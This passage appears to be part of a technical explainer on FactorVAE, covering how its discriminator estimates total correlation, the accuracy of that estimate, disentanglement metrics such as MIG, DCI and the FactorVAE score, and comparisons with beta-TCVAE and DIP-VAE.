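| (1.3, 0.4) | 0.51 | 0.02 | (1.3, −0.1) | 0.22 |

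Shuffling lowers the correlation to 0.05 without changing the values in either column. The log ratios of the real codes average 0.50, close to the true value of 0.51, although an average over only six codes would not usually be this close. Even this optimal discriminator misclassifies one real code and two shuffled codes at a threshold of one half, but the method depends more on accurate probabilities than on correct labels.

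The average should include negative log ratios such as the −0.27. *CLEAR* (2025), a method for separating style from content, uses a version of the penalty that sets them to zero. This keeps the estimate from going negative but also raises it, to 0.54 for the six codes.

### Which weights each update changes

The VAE update in stage 2 holds the discriminator's weights fixed. The reconstruction term changes both the encoder and the decoder, but the penalty changes only the encoder, since the decoder does not produce the codes. The penalty's gradient passes back through the discriminator to the code $z=\mu+\sigma\epsilon$ and from there to the encoder's means and standard deviations.

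In the example, the log ratio of a real code at (1, 0) falls if $z_1$ increases or $z_2$ decreases. The penalty therefore moves the code away from the diagonal on which the real codes concentrate, which weakens the correlation. The reconstruction term may counteract this, because a code becomes harder to decode as it moves closer to those of other images.

Stage 4 updates only the discriminator, with the codes as fixed inputs. The discriminator's loss does not include the weight γ, because the discriminator estimates the density ratio, which does not depend on γ for fixed codes. Multiplying the cross-entropy by γ would change only the size of the steps, not the optimum. For the same reason, Kim and Mnih note that changing the discriminator's learning rate is not equivalent to changing γ.

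Fixing the discriminator in stage 2 might seem to leave something out. When the encoder changes, the codes move, but the densities $q$ and $\bar q$ change as well, and the fixed discriminator does not register this. Amalanshu, Squires and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Implicit Expected Log Density Ratios*, prove that the gradient of such an average has two parts in general. For encoder weights θ they are

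$$\nabla_\theta\mathrm{TC}=\mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_z\log\frac{q(z)}{\bar q(z)}\cdot\nabla_\theta z\right]+\mathbb{E}_{q(z)}\Big[\nabla_\theta\log q(z)-\sum_j\nabla_\theta\log q(z_j)\Big].$$

FactorVAE computes only the first gradient term. For total correlation, the second term is zero because the gradient of a log-density averages to zero over samples from that density. This applies to both $q(z)$ and each marginal $q(z_j)$, since dimension $j$ of a real code is a sample from $q(z_j)$. An optimal discriminator would therefore give the encoder the correct gradient, and no gradient needs to pass through the shuffled codes.

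The first part depends on the slope of the log ratio, not its level. If the discriminator underestimated every log ratio by the same amount, the reported total correlation would be too low, but training would not change. If it halved every log ratio, the effect would be the same as halving γ. How strongly a given γ penalises total correlation therefore depends partly on the discriminator.

### Settings and stability

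In 2018 Kim and Mnih used the same discriminator for every data set: a fully connected network with six hidden layers of 1,000 units each. For ten-dimensional codes it has about five million weights, roughly twenty times as many as their dSprites encoder. Smaller discriminators also worked, but results improved slightly with size up to this point. Kim and Mnih trained both networks with the Adam optimiser and used a batch size of 64 for every data set. The VAE's learning rate was $10^{-4}$, and the discriminator's was $10^{-4}$ on dSprites and 3D faces and $10^{-5}$ on 3D Shapes, chairs and celebrity photographs. The published 2018 algorithm updates the discriminator once per VAE update, whereas the 2017 workshop version updated it five times.

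Training two networks against each other is known to be unstable in generative adversarial networks (GANs), where an image generator is trained against a classifier that is trained to distinguish its images from real ones. Kim and Mnih give two reasons why codes are easier than images. The first is that their codes had ten or fewer dimensions, while images have thousands. The second is that real and generated images often do not overlap at all, whereas real and shuffled codes do, because they share the same marginals and the encoder adds Gaussian noise to every code. Without overlap, a strong classifier separates the two sets perfectly and gives the generator little guidance on how to improve, so GAN researchers have added noise to the images or replaced the classifier with a different kind of critic. Kim and Mnih could use a strong discriminator without weakening it, and they found training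 stable with sufficiently large batches, with 64 being enough for ten dimensions.

FactorVAE also avoids a problem that *Distribution Matching in Variational Inference* (Rosca, Lakshminarayanan and Mohamed, 2018) identified in other combinations of VAEs and GANs. Many of these estimate the ELBO's KL term with a classifier, so they have no reliable value of the bound for tracking training or comparing models. FactorVAE computes this KL term in closed form and uses the discriminator only for the added penalty.

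### How accurate the estimate is

Kim and Mnih found that the discriminator consistently underestimated the true total correlation on dSprites. The true value still fell throughout training, and it fell further with a higher γ. They concluded that the discriminator's gradients were good enough to make the dimensions more independent. In *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators*, Song and Ermon (2019) make the related point that machine-learning applications usually need to raise or lower mutual information and seldom need to know its exact value.

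Rosca and colleagues measured much larger errors. They used the density-ratio trick on trained VAEs to estimate the divergence from the aggregate posterior to the prior, which includes total correlation. The VAEs did not change, so the classifiers had 500,000 steps to learn a fixed target. For comparison, they computed the divergence numerically, with a full pass through the data for each code.

| Data | Code dimensions | Numerical value (nats) | Classifier estimates (nats) | With noise in the classifier (nats) |
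|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured MNIST digits | 50 | 12.3 | 2.3 to 3.3 | 25,813 |
| Celebrity photographs | 100 | 100.3 | 14.8 to 19.0 | 720,141 |

The numerical values are credible. On the celebrity photographs, the average KL term was 112.4 nats, of which at most $\log 162{,}770\approx12.0$ can be mutual information, leaving at least 100. The classifiers' estimates were less than a fifth of that. Adding layers changed the estimates somewhat, while adding noise to the classifier's activations made it severely overconfident.

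The estimate tends to be too low, but these overestimates show that it isn't always. The average of $\log D/(1-D)$ is a lower bound on total correlation for only some discriminators. In the Gaussian example, a discriminator that doubled every correct log ratio would give an estimate of 1.02 nats instead of the correct 0.51.

The discriminator usually underestimates total correlation because its loss barely penalises errors in the log ratio once it classifies a code confidently and correctly. If a real code's true log ratio is 10 and the discriminator's is 5, it outputs 0.993 instead of the optimal 0.99995, and its cross-entropy on that code is 0.0067 nats instead of 0.00005. Correcting an error of five nats in the log ratio would improve the loss by less than 0.01 nats. Researchers call the general problem a density chasm. When two distributions lie far apart, a crude classifier separates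 their samples almost as well as an accurate one, so the samples provide little information about the size of the ratio.

Amalanshu and colleagues tested this in 2026 on pairs of three-dimensional Gaussians with known divergence, using 8,192 samples from each. The plain classifier in the table works as in FactorVAE. The telescoping method inserts intermediate distributions between the two and estimates a smaller ratio for each step. The last method, a variant of their own velocity flow matching, learns a gradual transformation between the two distributions along a path that also passes through the distribution used for averaging.

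| True divergence (nats) | Error, plain classifier | Error, telescoping | Error, flow-matching variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| 9 | 1.29 | 0.87 | 0.31 |
| 18 | 2.42 | 5.16 | 0.53 |
| 54 | 19.9 | 23.2 | 3.39 |

The plain classifier's average error grows from 7% of the true value at 1 nat to 37% at 54 nats. Intermediate distributions helped little here, although *Density Ratio Estimation with Stein Displacement Fields* (2026) lists them among recent ways to bridge the gap between distributions. FactorVAE probably operates at the lower end of this range, where the errors are smaller. Total correlation cannot exceed the divergence from the aggregate posterior to the prior, which Hoffman and Johnson put at 8.35 nats for a ten-dimensional VAE on MNIST, and the penalty reduces total correlation further. But a single Gaussian is also an easy case. Rosca and colleagues attribute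 their larger errors partly to the complicated shape of $q(z)$, a mixture of many thousands of Gaussians.

The number of samples also limits how large a total correlation can be guaranteed, however good the classifier is. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, proved that a lower bound on a KL divergence that holds with high confidence for every distribution cannot exceed roughly the logarithm of the number of samples. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) gives the limit as $\log n$ for two sets of $n$ samples, which is what the discriminator has. One batch of 64 codes could therefore guarantee at most about 4.2 nats. The discriminator receives about 19 million real codes over a dSprites run, whose logarithm is 16.8, but they come from an encoder that keeps changing. A discriminator can still produce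 a larger estimate, but the samples alone could not justify confidence in it.

The number of dimensions matters as well. In another experiment, Rosca and colleagues trained one Gaussian to match another by minimising a classifier's estimate of their divergence. With 1 or 10 dimensions, the true divergence fell even though the estimates were inaccurate, much as Kim and Mnih found. With 100 or 1,000 dimensions, training diverged even with a classifier of 100 million weights. Five classifier updates per step made the 100-dimensional case converge but didn't help with 1,000. FactorVAE's ten dimensions are within the range that worked, but the method may not extend to codes with hundreds.

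*Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* (2025) reports that neural networks recovered the mutual information between two 500-dimensional variables when only ten underlying variables, carrying 4 bits (about 2.8 nats), linked them. This suggests that the amount and structure of the dependence matter more than the number of latent dimensions, although the successful estimators used different losses from FactorVAE's and one of them clipped extreme ratios.

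Clipping can limit extreme ratios, and so can a relative density ratio, which compares $q(z)$ with an equal mixture of $q(z)$ and $\bar q(z)$ and therefore never exceeds 2. *Distributional Evaluation of Generative Models via Relative Density Ratio* (2025) recommends it because ordinary classifiers can give severely biased ratios when the distributions overlap poorly or the sample sizes differ. FactorVAE's sample sizes are equal, so only poor overlap is a concern. *Discovering and decoding latent mean-field structure with variational autoencoders* (2026) uses the relative ratio to measure total correlation because it is numerically more stable. Total correlation still requires the ordinary ratio, which is $r/(2-r)$ for a relative ratio $r$. When $r$ is close to 2, a small error in $r$ causes a large error in the ordinary ratio.

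To compare trained models, *Towards Better Understanding of Disentangled Representations via Mutual Information* (2019) evaluates the mixture of Gaussians directly instead of using the discriminator's estimate, which it rejects as biased. The paper justifies this slower calculation on the grounds that it is needed only once per model.

### Why low total correlation is not enough

Kim and Mnih consider low total correlation necessary but not sufficient for disentanglement, so penalising it would not guarantee disentanglement even if the estimate were perfect. Low total correlation is necessary only if the true factors are independent, as they assume. If the factors are correlated, a code that represents them accurately has a positive total correlation and is penalised for it.

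Low total correlation is not sufficient for disentanglement. This is clearest when the posterior collapses to the prior, because the optimal discriminator then outputs one half everywhere and the penalty is zero. The ELBO's reconstruction term normally prevents complete collapse, but partial collapse can also make the penalty zero. Kim and Mnih give the example of a model in which all dimensions but one have collapsed. Its total correlation is zero whatever the remaining dimension encodes, even a mixture of position and scale.

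A discriminator that is weak or lags behind the encoder can output one half while the latent dimensions are still dependent, so this output alone does not show that they are independent. *Flexibly Fair Representation Learning by Disentanglement* (2019), which uses the same technique to separate sensitive attributes from the rest of a code, treats independence as achieved if a strong adversary does no better than chance.

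A code can also keep all the information and have independent dimensions but still mix the factors. For example, an encoder could stretch each of the two dSprites position coordinates so that it followed a standard normal distribution, then take their sum and difference. These would be exactly independent, so the penalty would be zero, but each would still depend on both positions. Without the stretching, the sum and difference are not independent, because the positions are uniformly distributed and their difference must be near zero when their sum is near its maximum. Ignoring encoder noise and treating the positions as continuous, the total correlation of this unstretched code is about 0.31 nats, so a penalty with γ = 35 would add about 11 nats to the loss.

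## How disentanglement is scored

A code that mixes the factors can still have zero total correlation, so researchers measure disentanglement separately. They compare a trained model's codes with the known factors of a data set such as dSprites, usually using the encoder's mean $\mu$ as the code for each image.

### The metric of Higgins and colleagues

Higgins and colleagues introduced a metric alongside β-VAE in 2017. It tests whether a simple classifier can tell from the codes which factor a set of images has in common:

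1. Choose one of the $K$ factors, say scale.
2. Generate two images with the same scale and random values of every other factor.
3. Encode both images and take the absolute difference between their codes in each dimension.
4. Repeat for $L$ pairs and average the differences. This gives one vector with the label "scale".
5. Build many such vectors for all the factors and train a linear classifier to predict the label. The score is its accuracy.

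If one dimension represents only scale, its average difference is zero whenever scale is the shared factor, so the classifier can identify the factor from that zero alone.

Kim and Mnih showed in 2018 that a model can score 100% on this metric when it has disentangled only $K-1$ of the $K$ factors. They trained a β-VAE on dSprites and tested it on four factors, leaving out shape. The model got a perfect score using three dimensions, for horizontal position, vertical position and scale, even though it ignored orientation.

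The classifier can identify orientation by elimination. One of the three differences is zero when the images share a position coordinate or a scale, but none is zero when they share an orientation. A linear classifier can apply this rule by scoring each captured factor $-d_j$, where $d_j$ is the average difference in its dimension, and scoring orientation a constant $-t$. If $t$ lies between zero and the usual size of the differences, the right factor always gets the highest score.

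This works for only one missing factor. If Kim and Mnih had included shape and the model had ignored it too, the classifier would have had to guess between shape and orientation, and its accuracy would have been about 80%.

"Disentangling by Factorising" also found that the score kept rising as the classifier trained for longer, so it depended partly on when training stopped. A single evaluation took about 30 minutes on a graphics processor. A linear classifier can also combine several dimensions, so it may recognise a factor that no single dimension represents.

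### The FactorVAE score

Kim and Mnih's replacement, now known as the FactorVAE score, looks for the dimension that varies least when one factor is fixed. It starts by removing collapsed dimensions. Their means hardly change from image to image, so the normalisation in step 2 would divide by almost zero and magnify meaningless fluctuations. The remaining steps are:

1. Choose a factor, fix its value, and generate $L=100$ images in which all the other factors vary at random.
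2. Encode the images and divide each dimension by its standard deviation over the whole data set.
3. Find the dimension with the lowest variance among these images. That dimension and the fixed factor make up one vote.
4. Collect 800 votes and assign each dimension to the factor it occurs with most often. The score is the share of votes that match this assignment.

Suppose there are three factors and four dimensions, and $z_4$ has collapsed. The table gives invented variances for the other three dimensions, before and after normalisation.

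| Fixed factor | $z_1$ | $z_2$ | $z_3$ | Vote goes to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (whole data set) | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.20 | |
| Position | 0.045 → 0.05 | 0.76 → 0.95 | 0.19 → 0.95 | $z_1$ |
| Scale | 0.88 → 0.98 | 0.16 → 0.20 | 0.12 → 0.60 | $z_2$ |
| Orientation | 0.87 → 0.97 | 0.56 → 0.70 | 0.15 → 0.75 | $z_2$ |

Without normalisation, $z_3$ would win the votes for both scale and orientation simply because its codes span a small range. The last row is close, so other batches with a fixed orientation may favour $z_3$. After 100 votes per factor, the counts might be:

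| Dimension | Position | Scale | Orientation | Assigned factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $z_1$ | 100 | 0 | 0 | Position |
| $z_2$ | 0 | 95 | 58 | Scale |
| $z_3$ | 0 | 5 | 42 | Orientation |

The assignment matches 100 + 95 + 42 = 237 of the 300 votes, which gives a score of 0.79. Random guessing would give $1/K$, here 0.33, however many dimensions the code has.

Kim and Mnih report their scores as accuracies, so higher is better. However, they call the metric an error rate in their text, and the survey *Bridging Compositional and Distributional Semantics* (2025) repeats this description and treats lower values as better.

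The majority vote has no optimiser to tune, and an evaluation takes a few seconds. It also fixes the flaw in the earlier metric. When orientation is fixed for the β-VAE that did not encode it, all three dimensions keep nearly full variance, so those votes are spread across the dimensions and none counts as correct. The model would score about 0.75 instead of 1, which is still high for a model that misses a quarter of the factors. Scores on dSprites need the same caution, because it has five factors and a code that represents four perfectly and omits the fifth gets 0.8, close to the 0.81 of Kim and Mnih's best β-VAE.

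The FactorVAE score detects misalignment between a code's dimensions and the factors only when it is severe. Chen and colleagues credit the score with detecting misalignment, which the metric of Higgins and colleagues does not do. Suppose a code rotates the two position coordinates $x$ and $y$ by 30 degrees, so that $z_1=0.87x+0.5y$ and $z_2=-0.5x+0.87y$. Fixing $x$ leaves 25% of the variance in $z_1$ and 75% in $z_2$, and fixing $y$ does the reverse. Every vote for $x$ goes to $z_1$ and every vote for $y$ to $z_2$, so the score is perfect although both dimensions depend on both coordinates. The variances tie only at 45 degrees, where the dimensions are proportional to the sum and difference of $x$ and $y$.

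### MIG, DCI disentanglement and SAP

Three other common metrics start from a table that relates every factor to every dimension. They need labelled images but don't require generating new images with a chosen factor fixed.

Chen and colleagues proposed the mutual information gap (MIG) in 2018. For each factor $f_k$, it takes the dimension $z_{j_k}$ that carries the most information about the factor and subtracts the information in the runner-up:

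$$\mathrm{MIG}=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{1}{H(f_k)}\Big(I(z_{j_k};f_k)-\max_{j\neq j_k}I(z_j;f_k)\Big).$$

Dividing by the factor's entropy $H(f_k)$ keeps the result between 0 and 1. The subtraction lowers the score when a code spreads a factor over several dimensions, by rotation or duplication. In the 30-degree example, the gap for each coordinate is only about 0.55 nats, or 0.16 of the coordinate's 3.5 nats of entropy.

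The value also depends on how one estimates the information. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019) sorted each dimension's values into 20 bins. A dimension with 20 bins can carry at most $\log 20\approx3.0$ nats, which is less than the entropy of orientation or of either position coordinate in dSprites, so even an ideal code could not score above about 0.91 on dSprites. Chen and colleagues avoided binning by computing the information from the encoder's full distributions.

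DCI stands for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness, three scores that Eastwood and Williams proposed in 2018. To compute the first, Locatello and colleagues trained gradient-boosted decision trees to predict each factor from the whole code and recorded how much the trees relied on each dimension. For dimension $j$, let $R_j$ be its importances for the $K$ factors, scaled to sum to 1, and let $\rho_j$ be its share of all the importance in the table. Then

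$$\text{DCI disentanglement}=\sum_j\rho_j\big(1-H(R_j)\big),$$

with the entropy $H$ in logarithms to base $K$. A dimension that matters for only one factor contributes its full weight. With three factors and importances of 0.9, 0.1 and 0, it contributes 70% of its weight. Completeness applies the same idea to factors and asks whether each depends on a single dimension, while informativeness is the accuracy of the predictions.

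Separated attribute predictability (SAP), from Kumar and colleagues, also measures the gap between the best and second-best dimensions for a factor, but it uses the accuracy of a simple linear predictor instead of mutual information. A dimension with a curved relationship to a factor can therefore have a high MIG and a lower SAP.

The metrics therefore respond differently to the same fault. The next table shows which scores fall when an otherwise ideal code has one fault.

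| Fault in the code | FactorVAE score | MIG | DCI disentanglement | SAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No dimension represents one of the factors | Falls | Falls | Falls | Falls |
| Two dimensions both represent the same factor | Unchanged | Falls | Unchanged | Falls |
| One dimension fully determines two factors, and no other dimension represents them | Falls | Unchanged | Falls | Usually falls |
| Two dimensions rotate two factors by 30 degrees | Unchanged | Falls | Falls | Falls |

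MIG rewards codes that encode each factor in a single dimension, even if that dimension also encodes another factor. DCI disentanglement rewards dimensions that encode only one factor, even if several dimensions encode the same one. The FactorVAE score depends only on which dimension responds most to each factor, not on how cleanly that dimension isolates the factor.

### How far the metrics agree

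Kim and Mnih compared their score with the metric of Higgins and colleagues and found a Pearson correlation of 0.404, a Spearman rank correlation of 0.444 and a Kendall coefficient of 0.310. They describe this as a fairly high positive correlation, which seems generous. With a Pearson correlation of 0.404, a straight-line fit to one score explains about 16% of the variance in the other. With a Kendall coefficient of 0.310, the two metrics rank about 66% of pairs of models in the same order, compared with 50% expected by chance.

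Locatello and colleagues made a much larger comparison in 2019, with more than 12,000 models and seven data sets. They included a sixth metric, modularity, which uses mutual information to test whether each dimension depends on at most one factor. Rank correlations between the other metrics were strong on dSprites and on two variants of it, one with coloured shapes and one with a painted background. They were only mild on a third variant with a noisy background and on 3D Shapes, Cars3D (images of cars) and SmallNORB (photographs of toys). The metric of Higgins and colleagues agreed especially well with the FactorVAE score, as did MIG with DCI disentanglement.

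The close agreement of the first pair seems to conflict with Kim and Mnih's modest correlations. This may be because Kim and Mnih stopped training their linear classifier early to save time, which would have added noise to one of the two scores. The two studies also used different sets of models.

Which settings look best depends on the metric. Locatello and colleagues used one metric to choose a training method and penalty weight, then compared a new run at those settings with a randomly chosen model. On the same data set, the new run did at least as well in 80.7% of trials when they scored both models with the same metric, but in only 62.6% when they used a different one. In their 2020 extension of the study, they attribute the disagreement between metrics both to how the metrics define disentanglement and to how they estimate the relation between factors and dimensions.

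More recently, Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, tested several metrics on artificial codes whose quality they knew in advance. This removes any doubt about whether training had succeeded. Each metric failed in at least one common situation:

- **Extra dimensions.** For a code that mixed five factors linearly, DCI disentanglement rose from about 0.42 with 1.5 dimensions per factor to about 0.80 with ten, although the code was no less mixed. With two dimensions per factor, as in Kim and Mnih's dSprites models, the metrics still separated mixed codes from clean ones.
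- **Missing factors.** DCI disentanglement fell steadily as the researchers removed factors from a ten-factor code. The mean correlation coefficient, a metric that pairs each dimension with one factor and averages the correlations, stayed at 1 even when only one factor was left.
- **Correlated factors.** The mean correlation coefficient approached 1 for mixed codes when the factors themselves were strongly correlated, while DCI disentanglement fell close to zero for almost any mixing.
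- **Few samples.** With half as many dimensions as samples, the mean correlation coefficient gave pure noise a score of 0.83.

Joshi and colleagues did not test discrete factors or encoders that output distributions, so their results apply only indirectly to a VAE trained on dSprites, where shape is discrete. They recommend reporting the score of a random code alongside the model's score.

### Scoring without known factors

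All the metrics from 2017 and 2018 need the true factors. Higgins and colleagues' metric and the FactorVAE score also need a way to generate images with one factor fixed. Kim and Mnih note that this may be impossible if the data do not cover every combination of factors, and that their score is unsuitable for factors that are not independent. Locatello and colleagues used 10,000 labelled images to compute MIG, and another 5,000 to test the predictors for DCI and SAP. Researchers could use that many labels in training instead. Without labels, they have no score for choosing a model.

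These metrics are still used. *Disentanglement in Difference* (2025) reports MIG, DCI disentanglement and SAP on dSprites and 3D Shapes, and notes that the field has no standard metric. *GDLAM* (2026) applies MIG, DCI and modularity to codes for robot movements, where the known factors are six coordinates of the arm's motion and the state of its gripper. *Disentanglement Beyond Static vs. Dynamic* (2025) extends DCI to video and other sequences as part of a set of ten metrics.

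Other work changes the metrics. *Enhancing Interpretability in Generative Modeling* (2025) proposes a bounded version of SAP, partly because training a predictor for every evaluation takes a lot of computation. *Symbolic Disentangled Representations for Images* (2024) points out that the usual metrics assume one dimension per factor. It represents each factor with a whole vector, so it measures whether changing one part of the code changes only one property of the decoded image. All of these proposals still compare the code with known factors or properties.

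Lang, Rahman and Liu (2026), in *A Unified Latent Space Disentanglement VAE Framework with Robust Disentanglement Effectiveness Evaluation*, propose a score that does not, the latent space separation index (LSSI), together with a model called bfVAE. They run a latent traversal for each dimension and measure how much each output feature, such as a pixel or a column of a table, varies along it. These variances form a profile $A_k$ for each dimension $k$, and the index measures how little the profiles overlap:

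$$\mathrm{LSSI}=c_1c_2\,\frac{\sum_{k<j}\|A_k-A_j\|_1}{\sum_{k<j}\big(\|A_k\|_1+\|A_j\|_1\big)}.$$

The fraction is 1 if every dimension affects different features and 0 if all the profiles are identical. The factors $c_1$ and $c_2$ lower the score when the code affects few features or when one dimension dominates.

Lang and colleagues report that LSSI rises consistently with the two classifier metrics on simulated tables, but their results include exceptions. On a table with 15 columns and four true factors, β-VAE had the lowest LSSI of six methods, 0.37, but the third-highest FactorVAE score, 0.89. An ordinary VAE had a higher LSSI, 0.54, but a lower FactorVAE score, 0.84. On a table with 100 columns, β-VAE ranked last on both metrics.

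Images pose a more basic problem because separate factors often change the same pixels. In dSprites, horizontal and vertical position both affect nearly the whole area where the shape can appear, so a code that separated them perfectly would still have two similar profiles and a low LSSI. Lang and colleagues obtained a best LSSI of 0.18 on handwritten digits and 0.12 on celebrity photographs, but we cannot tell from these values whether the model mixed the factors or the factors share pixels.

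## Other penalties on dependence: beta-TCVAE, DIP-VAE and related methods

FactorVAE needs a second network because total correlation is hard to compute directly. Some related methods avoid this by estimating total correlation from a minibatch, as β-TCVAE (Chen et al., 2018) does, or by penalising something easier to measure. DIP-VAE (Kumar et al.) penalises the covariances between latent dimensions. AnnealedVAE, from *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE*, keeps the whole KL term close to a target that rises during training. The adversarial autoencoder (2015), like FactorVAE, trains a discriminator, but uses it to compare the codes with samples from the prior.

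The next table shows how heavily each method weights the three parts of the average KL term. The objectives for DIP-VAE and the adversarial autoencoder follow Kim and Mnih's descriptions. The last row is a variant of FactorVAE that they tested.

| Method | Weight on $I(x;z)$ | Weight on TC | Weight on dimension-wise KL | How training computes the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | β | β | β | Closed form for each image |
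| FactorVAE | 1 | 1 + γ | 1 | Closed form, plus a discriminator for the added TC |
| β-TCVAE | 1 | β | 1 | Gaussian densities within a minibatch |
| DIP-VAE-I | 1 | 1 | 1 | Closed form, plus a penalty on the covariance of the encoder means |
| DIP-VAE-II | 1 | 1 | 1 | Closed form, plus a penalty on the covariance of the sampled codes |
| AnnealedVAE | κ above the target, −κ below it | Same | Same | Closed form for each image |
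| Adversarial autoencoder | 0 | 1 | 1 | Discriminator between codes and prior samples |
| FactorVAE with the prior in place of the marginals | 1 | 1 + γ | 1 + γ | Closed form, plus a discriminator between codes and prior samples |

Kim and Mnih also mention an objective from Achille and Soatto's work on Information Dropout. It had separate weights on mutual information and total correlation, and none on dimension-wise KL. Achille and Soatto dismissed it as intractable, a problem that FactorVAE and β-TCVAE solve in different ways.

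### One objective, two estimators

β-TCVAE maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,z}\big[\log p(x|z)\big]-I(x;z)-\beta\,\mathrm{TC}-\sum_j\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z_j)\,\|\,p(z_j)\big).$$

When β = 1 + γ, beta-TCVAE's objective matches FactorVAE's term for term. *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, the conference version of the paper by Chen, Li and colleagues, also describes the two objectives as equivalent. If both methods could compute total correlation exactly, they would train the same model.

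Kim and Mnih got their best average score on dSprites with γ = 40, which puts a weight of 41 on total correlation, while Chen and colleagues used a weight of β = 6. The estimators may explain part of this gap, because FactorVAE's penalty is weaker if its discriminator underestimates how steeply the density ratio changes. But the groups also used different networks, batch sizes and disentanglement scores, so the error of either estimator can't be inferred from the gap.

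To estimate total correlation, β-TCVAE needs the density $q(z_i)$ of a code $z_i$ that the encoder sampled for image $x_i$. The exact density is an average over all $N$ images. Chen and colleagues use only the $M$ images in the current batch:

$$q(z_i)\approx\frac{1}{NM}\sum_{j=1}^{M}q(z_i|x_j).$$

They call this minibatch-weighted sampling. The batch always contains $x_i$ itself, whose Gaussian usually contributes most of the density at $z_i$. A batch drawn at random would rarely contain it, so the formula has to correct for the selection. A particular random batch has probability $(1/N)^M$, and the same batch with one image fixed in advance has probability $(1/N)^{M-1}$. The ratio of the two is $1/N$, which explains the extra factor in front of the sum. Averaging the logarithm over the batch gives

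$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z)}[\log q(z)]\approx\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}\Big[\log\sum_{j=1}^{M}q(z_i|x_j)-\log(NM)\Big],$$

and a similar formula gives the marginals $q(z_j)$.

The estimate has two sources of bias. The first is that the method never draws a batch without $x_i$, and reweighting can't restore what those batches would have contributed. As a result, the weights on the $M$ Gaussians add up to $1/N$ instead of 1. If the Gaussian for $x_i$ lies far from all the others, the true density is $q(z_i|x_i)/N$ and the estimate is too small by a factor of $M$. With a batch of 2,048, the size Chen and colleagues used on dSprites, this makes the log density 7.6 nats too low. If all the Gaussians coincide, the estimate is too small by a factor of $N$, which is 13.5 nats on dSprites.

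The second source of bias is the logarithm. Because it is concave, the average of the log of a noisy estimate lies below the log of its average. This bias would remain even if the density estimate were correct on average.

Chen and colleagues also derived a stratified version that removes the first bias. It gives the code's own Gaussian a weight of $1/N$ and spreads the remaining weight over $M$ other images, so that the weights add up to 1. In preliminary experiments it performed about as well as the simpler formula, which they kept.

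The bias does less harm in training than its size suggests, because the constants in the estimate of total correlation have no gradient and so do not affect what the encoder learns. For a $d$-dimensional code, these constants combine to $(d-1)\log(NM)$. With ten dimensions on dSprites and batches of 2,048, this is about 190 nats, which makes the raw estimate useless as a measurement.

β-TCVAE also has fewer parts to tune, because it has no discriminator to train. With ten dimensions and a batch of 2,048, minibatch-weighted sampling instead evaluates about 42 million one-dimensional Gaussian densities per step, a light load for a graphics processor. An exact calculation would take about 15 billion.

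### Why Kim and Mnih's batch estimate failed

Kim and Mnih's own batch estimate, which came out negative even with 10,000 images, replaced $q(z)$ by the mixture of the batch's Gaussians,

$$\hat q(z)=\frac1M\sum_{j=1}^{M}q(z|x_j),$$

but still drew the codes from the whole data set. Rewriting the estimate as a difference of two divergences shows how it can fall below zero:

$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z)}\Big[\log\hat q(z)-\sum_j\log\hat q(z_j)\Big]=\mathrm{KL}\Big(q(z)\,\Big\|\,\prod_j\hat q(z_j)\Big)-\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z)\,\|\,\hat q(z)\big).$$

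The last divergence measures how poorly the batch represents the data set. It exceeded the first because a batch of 10,000 contains only 1.4% of dSprites, so the Gaussian that produced a code is nearly always missing from the batch. Using such an estimate as a penalty would also wrongly encourage the encoder to narrow its Gaussians, because narrower Gaussians make the batch a worse match for the data and so lower the estimate.

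Drawing the codes from $\hat q(z)$ removes the mismatch. The estimate then becomes $\mathrm{KL}(\hat q(z)\,\|\,\prod_j\hat q(z_j))$, which is the true total correlation of the batch's mixture and cannot be negative. Minibatch-weighted sampling computes the same quantity, apart from a constant of $(d-1)\log N$, so Kim and Mnih's repaired estimate and β-TCVAE's have the same gradient for the same batch. Yet Kim and Mnih found a trade-off similar to β-VAE's, whereas Chen and colleagues found a better one than β-VAE's.

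Batch size may be part of the reason. A small batch can look strongly dependent even when the full set of codes is not, because with few images the first coordinate of a code is often enough to identify the image and so predict the other coordinates. For encoder posteriors with independent dimensions, the total correlation of the batch mixture is exactly

$$\sum_j I(z_j;i)-I(z;i),$$

where $i$ is the image's index within the batch. The second term cannot exceed $\log M$.

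Suppose a five-dimensional code follows a standard normal distribution over an unlimited data set, and every encoder posterior has a standard deviation of 0.1. The true total correlation is zero. In a batch of 64, each dimension carries about 2.2 nats of information about which example was encoded, while the whole code carries at most 4.2, so the total correlation within the batch is about 7 nats. In a batch of 2,048, it is about 4 nats. Once the Gaussians are well separated, the encoder can reduce this apparent dependence only by storing less information in each dimension, much as it does under β-VAE. If Kim and Mnih used their usual batch of 64, this effect would have been much stronger for them than for Chen and colleagues.

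### DIP-VAE penalises covariance only

DIP-VAE adds to the ordinary VAE objective a penalty on the distance between a covariance matrix $C$ and the identity matrix:

$$\lambda_{od}\sum_{i\neq j}C_{ij}^2+\lambda_d\sum_i(C_{ii}-1)^2.$$

The first sum discourages correlation between dimensions, and the second keeps each variance near 1. In DIP-VAE-I, $C$ is the covariance of the encoder means $\mu(x)$ over the data set. In DIP-VAE-II, it is the covariance of the sampled codes, which also includes the encoder's noise:

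$$\mathrm{Cov}[z]=\mathrm{Cov}[\mu(x)]+\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{diag}\,\sigma^2(x)\big].$$

The noise term is diagonal, so DIP-VAE-I and DIP-VAE-II penalise correlations identically and differ only in how they treat variances. The difference matters for collapsed dimensions, which have a constant mean and a noise variance of 1. DIP-VAE-II does not penalise them, because their total variance is already 1, but DIP-VAE-I does, because their means do not vary. When there are more dimensions than factors, DIP-VAE-I therefore pushes the encoder to use the spare ones.

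Computing covariances from a batch requires no discriminator and no Gaussian densities. However, zero covariance does not imply independence, and Kim and Mnih point out that the penalty ignores all moments above the second. For example, if $z_1$ is standard normal and $z_2=(z_1^2-1)/\sqrt2$, both have variance 1 and their covariance is zero, although $z_1$ determines $z_2$. An encoder could fill a spare dimension this way without any penalty.

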